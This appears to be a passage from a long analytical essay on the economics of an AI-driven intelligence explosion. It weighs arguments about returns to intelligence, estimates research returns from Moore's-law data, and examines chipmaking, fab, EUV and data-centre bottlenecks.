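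AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the claim that one system can never outdo a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. But Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, and a program can play huge numbers of games against itself without waiting for anything in the outside world. Few kinds of research share all these features.

Chollet also claimed that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast, but have ordinary computers and can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might then be 50 times as fast, whereas making the computers a thousand times as fast and leaving the researchers unchanged might speed it up fivefold at most. Unlike Chollet, he expects a very large gain from faster thinking, even though he accepts that limits on other inputs would waste most of the extra speed.

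The two also disagree about what the history of science implies. In his 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet argued that progress is linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. MIRI's reply broadly accepts this for recent decades but attributes it to bureaucracy and the need to teach every new person from scratch. AI could avoid that teaching by copying knowledge. Yudkowsky also counters that the world economy has grown exponentially. But that growth came partly from more people and capital, so it cannot show what better minds would have added.

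The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to assume that AI reaches human-level intelligence and questions only what happens next. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person: a seemingly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, while the thesis has to hold over many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so intelligence is not the same as the ability to design intelligent machines.

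Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing the researchers with AI would not remove it.

This is a good reason to expect research to get harder, but the growth equation already accounts for that. The drug figures come from researchers whose brains stayed much the same throughout, so the figures cannot show how quickly a better mind would solve the same problems, or whether its advantage would grow faster than the difficulty.

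Thorstad also raises bottlenecks as an objection. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't change, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy did not stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat. But finding a way around a bottleneck can take years. A tenfold limit is also little comfort to anyone worried about the consequences, since it would still allow a decade of progress in a year.

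### Chess and the choice of scale

In 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tried to use chess to estimate the returns to intelligence. For more than 30 years, computer speed and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, while the programs' Elo ratings rose almost linearly. Each doubling of the inputs therefore added about the same number of Elo points, a pattern called logarithmic returns.

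Felten suggested that designing machines might work the same way. If *I* is a machine's intelligence, then

d*I*/d*t* ∝ log *I*

If a machine's rate of self-improvement were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would improve itself only six times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10. Its intelligence would grow roughly as *t* × log *t*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten called such diminishing returns very plausible but did not claim to have proved them. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of underground oil reservoirs.

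The equation contains a second assumption, which the chess data do not support or refute. It lets design ability determine how many units of intelligence a machine adds. If the same ability determined the percentage improvement instead, the equation would become

d*I*/d*t* ∝ *I* × log *I*

This is Ord's example of growth that overtakes every exponential. Logarithmic returns could therefore lead to almost linear growth or to very rapid acceleration, depending on how design ability turns into better machines.

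The evidence from chess is also hard to interpret, because the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, which is a straight line on the Elo scale. A player who is 100 Elo points ahead can expect to score 64% in a match, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. The programs' odds against a fixed opponent therefore grew exponentially, by about 33% a year.

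Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) concedes that the two scales make identical predictions. Felten still preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's player classes are equally wide on that scale. These are good reasons to use Elo for ranking people, but they do not establish how much an extra Elo point, or its equivalent in another skill, would contribute to research.

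Thorstad points out that the number of transistors in the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He asks anyone who says they did to explain what that number means and why it should lead to proportionately better design. The demand is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that performance improved only linearly.

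Error rates have the same ambiguity. Suppose an AI system gets 99% of its tasks right and then improves to 99.9%. Its accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point, but the average number of tasks between mistakes has grown from 100 to 1,000. If accuracy then reached 100%, that number would become infinite, though accuracy would have risen by only another 0.1 percentage points. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a similar example to show that a singularity on one scale can be an ordinary finite improvement on another.

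Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't create or remove a finite-time singularity, because the measure and its logarithm reach infinity on the same date. For shorter-term predictions, it is more useful to measure directly how much a system speeds up research, as Cunningham and colleagues' condition does.

Chess skill also has a ceiling on either scale. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play corresponds to a rating of about 3,600. The program AlphaZero, rated roughly 3,500, would score about 36% against a perfect player.

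### What a very capable mind still has to wait for

Research in most fields depends on facts that no amount of thinking can supply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed such limits in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much one more worker adds when everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, for example. Amodei proposed asking the same question about "marginal returns to intelligence", and listed five things that could keep them low:

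- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time however clever the experimenter is.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
- Complexity. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow until prediction fails, and a far better mind might see only slightly further ahead.
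- Human institutions. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits can delay technologies that already work.
- Physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and there are limits to how densely engineers can pack transistors on a chip.

Amodei expected intelligence to get around some of these limits over time, for instance through experiments that yield more information or laboratory methods that replace slow tests on animals. In the essay, he imagined AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and forecast that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. The forecast is an informed guess, but it shows how someone can expect enormous benefits from AI and still believe that most of its extra intelligence would be wasted.

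Most of the limits on Amodei's list don't apply to mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory or new measurements, and a computer can check every step. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language made for such checks.

Scientists in other fields often have to wait much longer for an answer. If AI made new hypotheses easy to produce while experiments stayed almost as slow, testing would become the bottleneck.

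Science could speed up even as the backlog of untested ideas grew. Researchers might test more ideas than before but think of new ones even faster. They might also choose better ideas to test, which would make each experiment more valuable.

### Fast progress in work that a computer can check

AI can learn fastest on tasks where answers are easy to check. In a common training method, a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for answers that a program verifies as correct, such as code that passes its tests. With more computing power, the model can practice more. No program can reliably grade a research agenda or a theory of what caused a war, so the method is much harder to use on such work. Ord notes that much of AI's recent progress has relied on training with verifiable answers. Performance may level off on open-ended tasks that lack them.

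A narrow measure could become infinite while broad ability stayed limited. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies this point to METR's time horizon, which could become infinite if AI did the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability. Such a system might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, since the test measures neither ability. Unlimited effective compute might leave the same gaps if current training methods could not teach skills that nobody knows how to score.

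AI research includes work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and work whose value may stay unclear for years, such as pursuing a new research direction. If AI mastered only the first kind, a laboratory would remain in the top row of the table above, where ten times as much AI labour raises output by 10%.

However, the boundary between the two kinds of work can move. Choosing a promising approach to a conjecture is fairly open-ended, but checking the finished proof is mechanical, so practice on many checked proofs may also improve an AI's choice of approach.

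## How much research effort Moore's law has needed

Whether AI could keep accelerating by doing its own research depends partly on how quickly the research gets harder, and computer chips provide a long record of that. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, is a standard example in arguments that progress takes ever more effort. Transistor counts go back to the early 1970s, and chip companies publish what they spend on research. Chips are also relevant because AI systems doing research would run on them.

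### Researchers as a unit of spending

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014. Jones is the economist whose growth equation most models of an intelligence explosion now use. The study splits progress into two factors:

growth rate of transistor density = research effort × research productivity

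The growth rate stayed at about 35% a year throughout, compounded continuously, which means a doubling every two years. To measure research effort, the economists added up the research and development (R&D) budgets of leading semiconductor companies and divided the total by researchers' wages. A "researcher" is therefore a unit of spending. A company that spends $10 million when researchers earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if it employs only 40 and spends the rest on machines.

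By this measure, doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed the same, each researcher's productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

That conclusion depends on how the study defines an idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the study defines ideas so that a steady flow of them produces steady percentage growth. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the same data would show productivity rising about 64,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is a convenience, and that a more accurate title might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

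Percentages are the right measure for the question of an intelligence explosion, because doubling the computing power of every chip doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, whether the doubling took a thousand extra transistors or a billion. The returns to research, *r*, can also be calculated without defining an idea.

### From an 18-fold increase to an *r* of 5

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 18-fold increase as evidence that research gets harder, while also suggesting that automated researchers might more than make up for it. The increase looks much less forbidding next to the improvement it paid for:

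doublings of density = 43 years × 0.35 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 21.7

doublings of research effort = log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2

*r* ≈ 21.7 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 5.2

The annual growth rates give the same answer. Research effort grew by about 6.7% a year and transistor density by 35%, so the difficulty parameter β is only about 0.19 if the duplication parameter λ is 1.

Each doubling of density took about 14% more research effort than the one before, which compounds to a factor of 18 over nearly 22 doublings. If chips could do all of the research, each doubling would double the available research effort, while the next doubling would require only about 14% more. In the simplest model, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, so the best-known evidence that research gets harder puts chips far above the threshold. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional way to infer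 an explosion from historical growth rates.

The calculation gives only the ratio of λ to β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a conservative estimate that 100 times as much effort within a year would speed up research only about 30-fold, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.75. With that value, β for chips would be about 0.14 and any acceleration would be gentler.

AI companies buy computing power, which need not improve at the same rate as transistors. Forethought looked at computing power per dollar and also found about five doublings for each doubling of hardware R&D. This makes it less likely that the high *r* results only from counting transistors.

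Returns this high have large effects in models of the whole economy. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column by economists about their own model, combines the estimates of Bloom and colleagues with others for AI algorithms. In the model, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth. This threshold depends on labour's share of the economy and on how quickly research returns diminish, so any error in the estimates for chips would also affect the threshold.

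### How wrong could the count be?

The measure of effort is rough and has changed a great deal. In a preliminary version from January 2017, Bloom and colleagues put the increase at more than 75-fold. In the published paper, they put it at 18-fold, or 8-fold when they use patents to estimate how much of each company's R&D concerns semiconductors. Only about a tenth of Intel's patents in the 2010s were in semiconductors, according to Guzey and colleagues, and Intel influences the estimate more than any other company.

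Guzey and colleagues then add hypothetical corrections of their own. Semiconductor research now covers solar cells, sensors and other products besides processors. If this halved the share of research relevant to transistor density, the increase in research effort would be only 4-fold.

| How effort is counted | Increase in effort | Doublings of effort | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, 2017 draft | 75-fold | 6.2 | 3.5 |
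| Bloom and colleagues, 2020, all R&D | 18-fold | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Bloom and colleagues, 2020, semiconductor R&D | 8-fold | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Guzey and colleagues, R&D relevant to density | 4-fold | 2.0 | 10.9 |

Another correction would account for a decline in researchers' ability. If the most gifted people moved into software, and the typical chip researcher slipped from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%, Guzey and colleagues guess that each researcher might have only a quarter as many ideas. In that case, effective research effort did not grow at all. They consider it extremely unlikely that the effort needed for a doubling stayed constant, but use the example to show how much the 18-fold figure depends on factors it leaves out.

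All of these corrections to the 18-fold figure raise *r*, so anyone who uses them to argue that chip research has not become much harder also makes an explosion look easier to start.

Undercounting research effort would have the opposite effect. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that measures of research effort can miss discoveries in neighbouring fields and improvements in scientific equipment. Bloom and colleagues gave up on a similar study of the price of light because too many kinds of research had contributed, from electric generators to LEDs. Chips also depend on research in optics, chemistry and materials science. If that research grew faster than the chip companies' budgets, the true *r* is below 5.2.

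But only an enormous error would bring *r* down to 1. Total research effort would have had to grow as fast as transistor density, more than three-million-fold in 43 years. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that AI could supply everything the historical research budgets paid for.

### What share of chip research is thinking?

An R&D budget pays for engineers, but also for equipment, materials and trial production. AI researchers can directly replace only the thinking. Cunningham and colleagues show how to combine such inputs. The growth rate of total research effort is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. If thought makes up a share *s* and everything else stays fixed, then

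growth rate of research effort = *s* × growth rate of thought

Suppose that AI does all the thinking and runs on a fixed number of chips, which new and better ones regularly replace. Doubling the power of the chips doubles the amount of thought. This adds *s* doublings to research effort, which in turn produces *s* × *r* doublings of chip power. The loop sustains acceleration if

*s* × *r* > 1

With an *r* of 5.2, *s* has to exceed about 19%, so chip research would still just pass the threshold if four-fifths of the budget went to equipment and trial production. The other estimates of *r* in the table give minimum values of *s* between 9% and 29%.

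The further *s* lies above the threshold, the sharper the acceleration. Assume that λ is 1, the first doubling under AI takes two years and factories can adopt new technology without delay. If research consisted entirely of thinking, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take less than five years in total. If half of research were thinking, each doubling would take 81% as long as the last, and the total would be a little over ten years. If only a tenth were thinking, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last.

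Forethought accepts that the figure of five doublings per doubling of R&D is lower if only thinking is counted as R&D, and that it falls further as chips approach physical limits. It still expects the figure to stay above one, and bases its 65% estimate for the chip technology loop on this.

However, the condition *s* × *r* > 1 assumes that thought and equipment can easily replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Each input then keeps its importance however abundant the other becomes. If thought is half of research, for example, quadrupling it doubles total effort even when the laboratory already has a million times as much thought as equipment.

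Real chip research probably does not work like that. Better reasoning can make experiments more informative, so engineers might need half as many test wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips). But they still have to make something from a new material to find out how it behaves in a factory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that equipment and labour complement each other in research, so adding more AI thinking becomes less and less useful.

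The next table compares the two cases. Thought starts as half of research, *r* is 5 and the amount of equipment never changes. The last three columns use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes equipment harder to replace.

| Amount of thought | Total effort, easy substitution | Total effort, harder substitution | Weight of thought (*s*), harder substitution | *s* × *r*, harder substitution |
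|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 33% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 11% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.9 | 6% | 0.3 |

If substitution is harder, progress accelerates only until thought has quadrupled. After that, *s* × *r* is below 1 and progress slows. Total research effort can never reach twice its starting level, because equipment limits it. If thought started as 80% of research, acceleration would last until thought had grown 16-fold, and total effort could grow at most fivefold.

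The historical value of *r* cannot settle which case is closer to reality. Companies increased both research labor and equipment over the same decades, so the record doesn't show what would happen if research labor grew a thousandfold and equipment stayed fixed. A company would buy more equipment too if it could, so the outcome also depends on money and suppliers.

### Fifty years of computer-aided design

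A weaker version of this loop has existed since the 1970s. Engineers drew the layouts of early microprocessors by hand, which became impossible as transistor counts rose into the millions and then billions. Software now places and connects most of the transistors, simulates the circuit and looks for errors before a factory makes the chip. That software runs on earlier chips, so better chips have helped engineers design better ones. Yet the doubling time for transistor density stayed at about two years instead of getting shorter.

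Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) report in *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* that growth over longer periods was faster than exponential. But research effort rose too, so a rising growth rate would not by itself show that computers were speeding up their own improvement.

Research clearly became harder during the chip era, at least as measured by percentage growth. If it had not, 18 times the effort would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. Even with a λ of 0.75, to allow for duplicated work, it would have fallen to about 12 weeks. Unless the spending figures are badly wrong, rising difficulty offset nearly all of the extra effort.

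Computers improved far more than 18-fold, yet they did not make up for the difficulty, probably because they did only a small part of the research. A program that draws a chip layout in an hour saves engineers weeks, but people still have to decide what to build, develop the manufacturing process and interpret failed tests.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by wages, which misses some of what computers contributed. A computer that costs as much as ten researchers counts as ten researchers, whether it was built in 1975 or 2010. The later machine is far more powerful, but its extra help isn't counted as effort, so research appears to have become harder more slowly than it did.

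If computing made up 10% of research and each dollar bought 35% more computing every year, better computers would have added 3.5% a year to research effort, on top of the 6.7% from higher spending. The underlying β would then be 0.29, of which better computers offset 0.10 and higher spending offset the other 0.19. Progress could have accelerated without more spending only if computing had made up more than 29% of research.

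The historical *r* already includes the benefit of existing design software, so only thinking that people did during those decades and that AI newly takes over counts toward the threshold of 0.19. A real feedback loop could run for fifty years without an explosion because the machines' share of the work was too small to offset the growing difficulty of improving chips. An AI that did most of the thinking could make that share large enough.

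There is also a social explanation for the steady pace. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) describes Moore's law as a benchmark and goal as well as an observation. From the 1990s, the industry published joint roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would require. A company that supplies one part of the production process gains little by finishing years before the others but risks losing customers if it is late. Companies may therefore have spent whatever it took to stay on schedule.

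A schedule can help explain why progress was so regular, but it cannot make an impossible target achievable. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. He then lengthened the period to two years as new data came in, so at least once the target was changed to fit the technology. Moore's law had also held for two decades before the joint roadmaps appeared.

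If companies did adjust their spending to meet a fixed target, the estimate of *r* is still valid, because the 18-fold increase measures how much more effort it took to keep up the same pace. But the estimate would be too low if the same spending could have produced faster progress without the roadmap.

### Learning by making chips

All these calculations assume that research caused the improvement, which is hard to confirm. Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should at least explain the data better than the assumption that effort has no effect (λ = 0). They found that measures often fail this test. When effort and technology both rise smoothly for decades, almost anything else that rises smoothly fits the data about as well.

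Production also rose for decades, and many engineers and economists think that it drives progress. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, observed in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane fell as factories made more of them. The general form, now known as Wright's law, is

cost = *a* × *X*^(−*w*)

where *X* is the number of units ever produced, *a* is a constant and *w* measures how strongly experience reduces costs. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, whether the doubling takes a month or ten years. Moore's law, stated in the same terms, has the cost falling by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much anyone produces.

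*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that Moore's law and Wright's law can both hold. If total production grows by a steady percentage each year, cost also falls by a steady percentage under Wright's law. With continuous compounding, production growth of 50% a year and a *w* of 0.7 would give a fall of 35% a year. Research effort that grew by 6.7% a year and had an *r* of 5.2 would give the same fall, so we could not tell from costs alone which explanation was right.

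In *Statistical basis for predicting technological progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these and other formulas by using part of the historical data on each technology to forecast the rest. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again did only slightly better. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and the errors were of similar size.

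A small advantage in forecasting is weak evidence about causes. Production might reduce costs through experience, but lower costs also increase sales and therefore production. Research could drive both the fall in costs and the rise in production. An experiment would easily separate these explanations. If a chip company closed its laboratories but kept its factories running, its costs would keep falling as before under a strict reading of Wright's law, whereas progress would stop under Jones's equation.

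It is hard to believe that manufacturing experience alone explains the improvement in chips. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only how the manufacturing of a fixed design improves as workers gain experience and better tools. Moore's law has required new designs and new manufacturing processes every few years, so practice at making the chips of 1971 could not by itself have produced those of 2014.

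Still, engineers learn some things from production. When a factory starts making a new kind of chip, they find out which steps cause defects, and they use that knowledge to develop the next generation. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast wouldn't get this information any sooner unless the factory also ran faster or the AI could learn more from each wafer.

If half of the historical improvement came from production experience, research alone produced only about 2.6 doublings of density for each doubling of effort. Thought would then have to make up more than 38% of research, instead of 19%, to sustain acceleration. That is still achievable, but it leaves much less room for equipment that thought can't replace.

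Wright's law also implies a feedback loop that needs no AI researchers. Cheaper chips lead to more sales, and more production makes chips cheaper. The loop can sustain acceleration if *w* multiplied by the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%) exceeds 1. If each doubling of production cut costs by 30%, sales would have to rise by nearly 2% for every 1% fall in price. Demand for AI might well respond that strongly, but the loop can run only as fast as factories can make the extra chips.

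## Money, factories and suppliers in chip production

A better chip doesn't help AI research until it is running in a data centre. Before that, engineers have to design it, a fab has to make it, other factories have to join it to memory and build it into a server, and the server needs a building with enough electricity. AI can speed up the work that is mostly thinking, but much of the time goes into construction, processing and waiting, which money can only partly shorten.

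### From an idea to installed computing

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Engineers design the circuit, and a mask maker writes its pattern onto a set of masks. A fab uses these masks as templates to print the pattern on silicon wafers with light, building up the transistors and wiring layer by layer. Packaging joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The packaged chips then go into servers, which sit in racks in a data centre.

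| Stage | Rough duration | What takes up the time |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a new manufacturing process | 2–4 years | Thought and repeated test wafers |
| Designing a chip for an existing process | 1–2 years | Mostly thought |
| Making the masks | Weeks | Calculation, then processing |
| Trial production of a new process | About a year | Processing and waiting for results |
| Building a fab | 2–3 years | Construction |
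| Bringing the fab to full output | 1–2 years | Processing and learning from defects |
| Making one batch of wafers | 3–5 months | Processing |
| Making the memory | About 6 months, alongside the wafers | Processing |
| Packaging | Weeks to months | Processing and waiting for a free slot |
| Assembling servers | Weeks to months | Assembly |
| Building a data centre and connecting it to power | 1–3 years, sometimes far longer | Construction, permits and waiting for equipment |

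The figures for fabs come from TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), in which chief executive C.C. Wei told investors there were "no shortcuts". Three months later, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. Most of the other durations are rough industry norms. Some stages overlap, so adding the rows would overstate the total.

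TSMC's own projects support its claim to investors that newcomers can't catch up quickly, though the company has an interest in making that claim. By July 2026, its next major process, called A14, was close to 90% on the company's measures of device performance and of yield, the share of test memory chips that work. TSMC still planned trial production for 2027 and volume production for 2028.

TSMC's second fab in Arizona needs even less research, because it will use a process that the company has run in volume since late 2022. The building was complete by April 2026. According to Zhang Yaqi (2026) of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, TSMC was installing the machines in October and had brought the start of production forward to the third quarter of 2027, still more than a year after the building was finished.

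A new chip design can use an existing process without waiting years for a new fab, so AI chips improve every year or two. TSMC also develops several processes at once. One entered volume production at the end of 2025, and the A14 process should follow in 2028, with two variants of it in 2029. Improvements therefore come more often than once every five to seven years, even though the lag is that long. The lag does delay feedback, because chips made with A14 can't help to develop A14.

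### What a leading fab costs

In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, which Wei said would probably pay for four or more fabs, including packaging plants. That comes to at most $25 billion each. When TSMC started building a very large fab in Taiwan in 2010, it estimated the cost at about $9.3 billion. The Taiwanese fab was designed for far more wafers than a typical Arizona one, so the cost per wafer of capacity has risen much more than the cost per fab.

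TSMC spent $101 billion on fabs and equipment over the three years to 2025. It first set its 2026 budget at $52–56 billion, then raised it in July to $60–64 billion. The new budget is nearly twice its average annual spending over those three years. Between 70% and 80% of the budget is for advanced processes, and 10–20% is for packaging, testing, masks and other items.

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its sales growth forecast in October but kept the same capital budget. TSMC could have afforded to spend more, since it held about $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June.

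Wei explained in July that each customer gives an honest and ambitious forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because customers can't all sell as much as they hope. TSMC therefore checks whether its customers' customers are building the data centres that would house the chips. A laboratory that expected an intelligence explosion might want ten times as many chips, but TSMC would have to trust that the demand was real years before it could fill the order. If demand fell in the meantime, TSMC would still have to pay for the fabs.

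Gaining experience also takes time, even for a company with plenty of money. Wei said that choosing a manufacturing technology and bringing it to full output is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", since a customer has to make test chips and work with the manufacturer for about five years. Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, will test how much a rich newcomer can shorten that process. Zhang reports that by October TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC ran the plant.

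### Three decades for one machine

The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Earlier machines used 193-nanometre light and needed several passes to print the finest patterns. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by striking about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

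The Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita presented early images printed with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in 1986. American national laboratories and chip companies worked on the method through the 1990s. ASML, a Dutch company, delivered prototype machines to two research centres in 2006, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and promised it about €1.4 billion for research. Mass production with EUV began only in 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita's presentation.

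It is hard to know how many of those years better thinking would have saved. Some of the delay came from several companies doubting EUV and giving up on it, and a convincing analysis might have kept them working on it. But the light source also took years longer than planned to become bright enough. Engineers had to build one version after another and run each long enough to see how quickly the tin damaged the mirrors. Much more intelligent engineers might have needed fewer versions, but they would still have had to build and test some.

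High-NA EUV, the next version of the technology, prints finer patterns. ASML began delivering the first machine to Intel at the end of 2023. According to Zhang, TSMC plans to adopt High-NA EUV in 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

ASML is still the only company that makes EUV machines. It gets the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips.

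Doubling the output of AI chips would require most of these companies to expand, and each makes its own forecasts. If ASML waits for TSMC's orders before it enlarges its factory, and Zeiss waits for ASML's, the delays add up. If they all expand at once, the delays overlap, but every company is betting on orders it has not received. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had announced the day before that it would expand EUV capacity for 2028.

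On the same call, TSMC's finance chief said the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, because it arranges equipment with suppliers well in advance. It still might not be able to expand much faster than planned. In October, Park Ji-eun (2026) of the South Korean outlet iNews24 reported that TSMC considered chipmaking equipment still in tight supply and expected chips to be scarcer in 2027 than in 2026.

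### More chips and better chips

Despite these delays, AI computing capacity is growing very fast. In January 2026, Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* put the growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

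The earlier figure includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Part of this growth comes from better chips and part from buying more of them. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps develop Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The average chip therefore became about 1.2 times as powerful.

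Epoch AI found that OpenAI's data centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing grew around fourfold each year. It also found that the record for computing at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a doubling time of ten months for the record in power capacity.

| | Growth in computing | Growth in quantity | Left over for better hardware | Share of the growth due to quantity |
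|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs from Broadcom, one quarter | 2× | 1.65× (chips) | 1.2× | 72% |
| OpenAI, per year | 4× | 3× (power) | 1.3× | 79% |
| Largest data centre, per year | 3.3× | 2.3× (power) | 1.4× | 70% |

The last column measures growth in doublings, so the shares from quantity and quality add up to 100%. In all three cases, between 70% and 80% of the growth came from more hardware. If the quantity of hardware had stayed fixed, computing power at OpenAI and in the largest data centre would have grown by about 30–40% a year instead of tripling or quadrupling.

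Even the "better hardware" column includes some extra manufacturing, because one new chip can contain much more silicon than an old one. TSMC already produces packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing packages 14 times as large. The manufacturing process itself is improving more slowly. TSMC expects about three years of work to make A14 chips close to 20% denser than chips from the process that entered volume production in late 2025, and to cut power use by 25–30% at the same speed.

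However, counting arithmetic operations may understate what better hardware contributes. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. If three-quarters of the growth in computing capacity came from more chips rather than better ones, only about half of the growth in capacity to run agents did. Capacity to run agents is also closer than computing capacity to what a laboratory with automated researchers would need.

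Buying more chips counts as feedback only if better AI earns the money for them, which it does to some extent. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But according to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies are on course to spend more on capital projects by the end of 2026 than their operations bring in. Beyond that point, further growth in this spending depends on savings, loans or investors.

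### Packaging, memory and power

Production of AI chips has been able to grow faster than chip factories' total output partly because it started as a small share of that output. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production, which makes processors. The rest went into phones, personal computers and other products. Epoch AI points out that AI chip designers could get a larger share by outbidding other buyers.

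Shifting existing production to AI processors could increase their supply at most about eightfold, or three doublings, without new fabs. After that, the supply of AI chips could grow no faster than the chip industry as a whole. TSMC's sales already show this shift. In the second quarter of 2026, sales for high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose by 20% and reached 66% of revenue, while smartphone sales fell by 4%.

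Total capacity has grown much more slowly. Park reports that TSMC said in October its capacity had historically increased by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year. Unless capacity grows much faster in 2026, most of the company's 44% growth in sales must come from more expensive wafers and from moving production to newer processes. For example, TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips.

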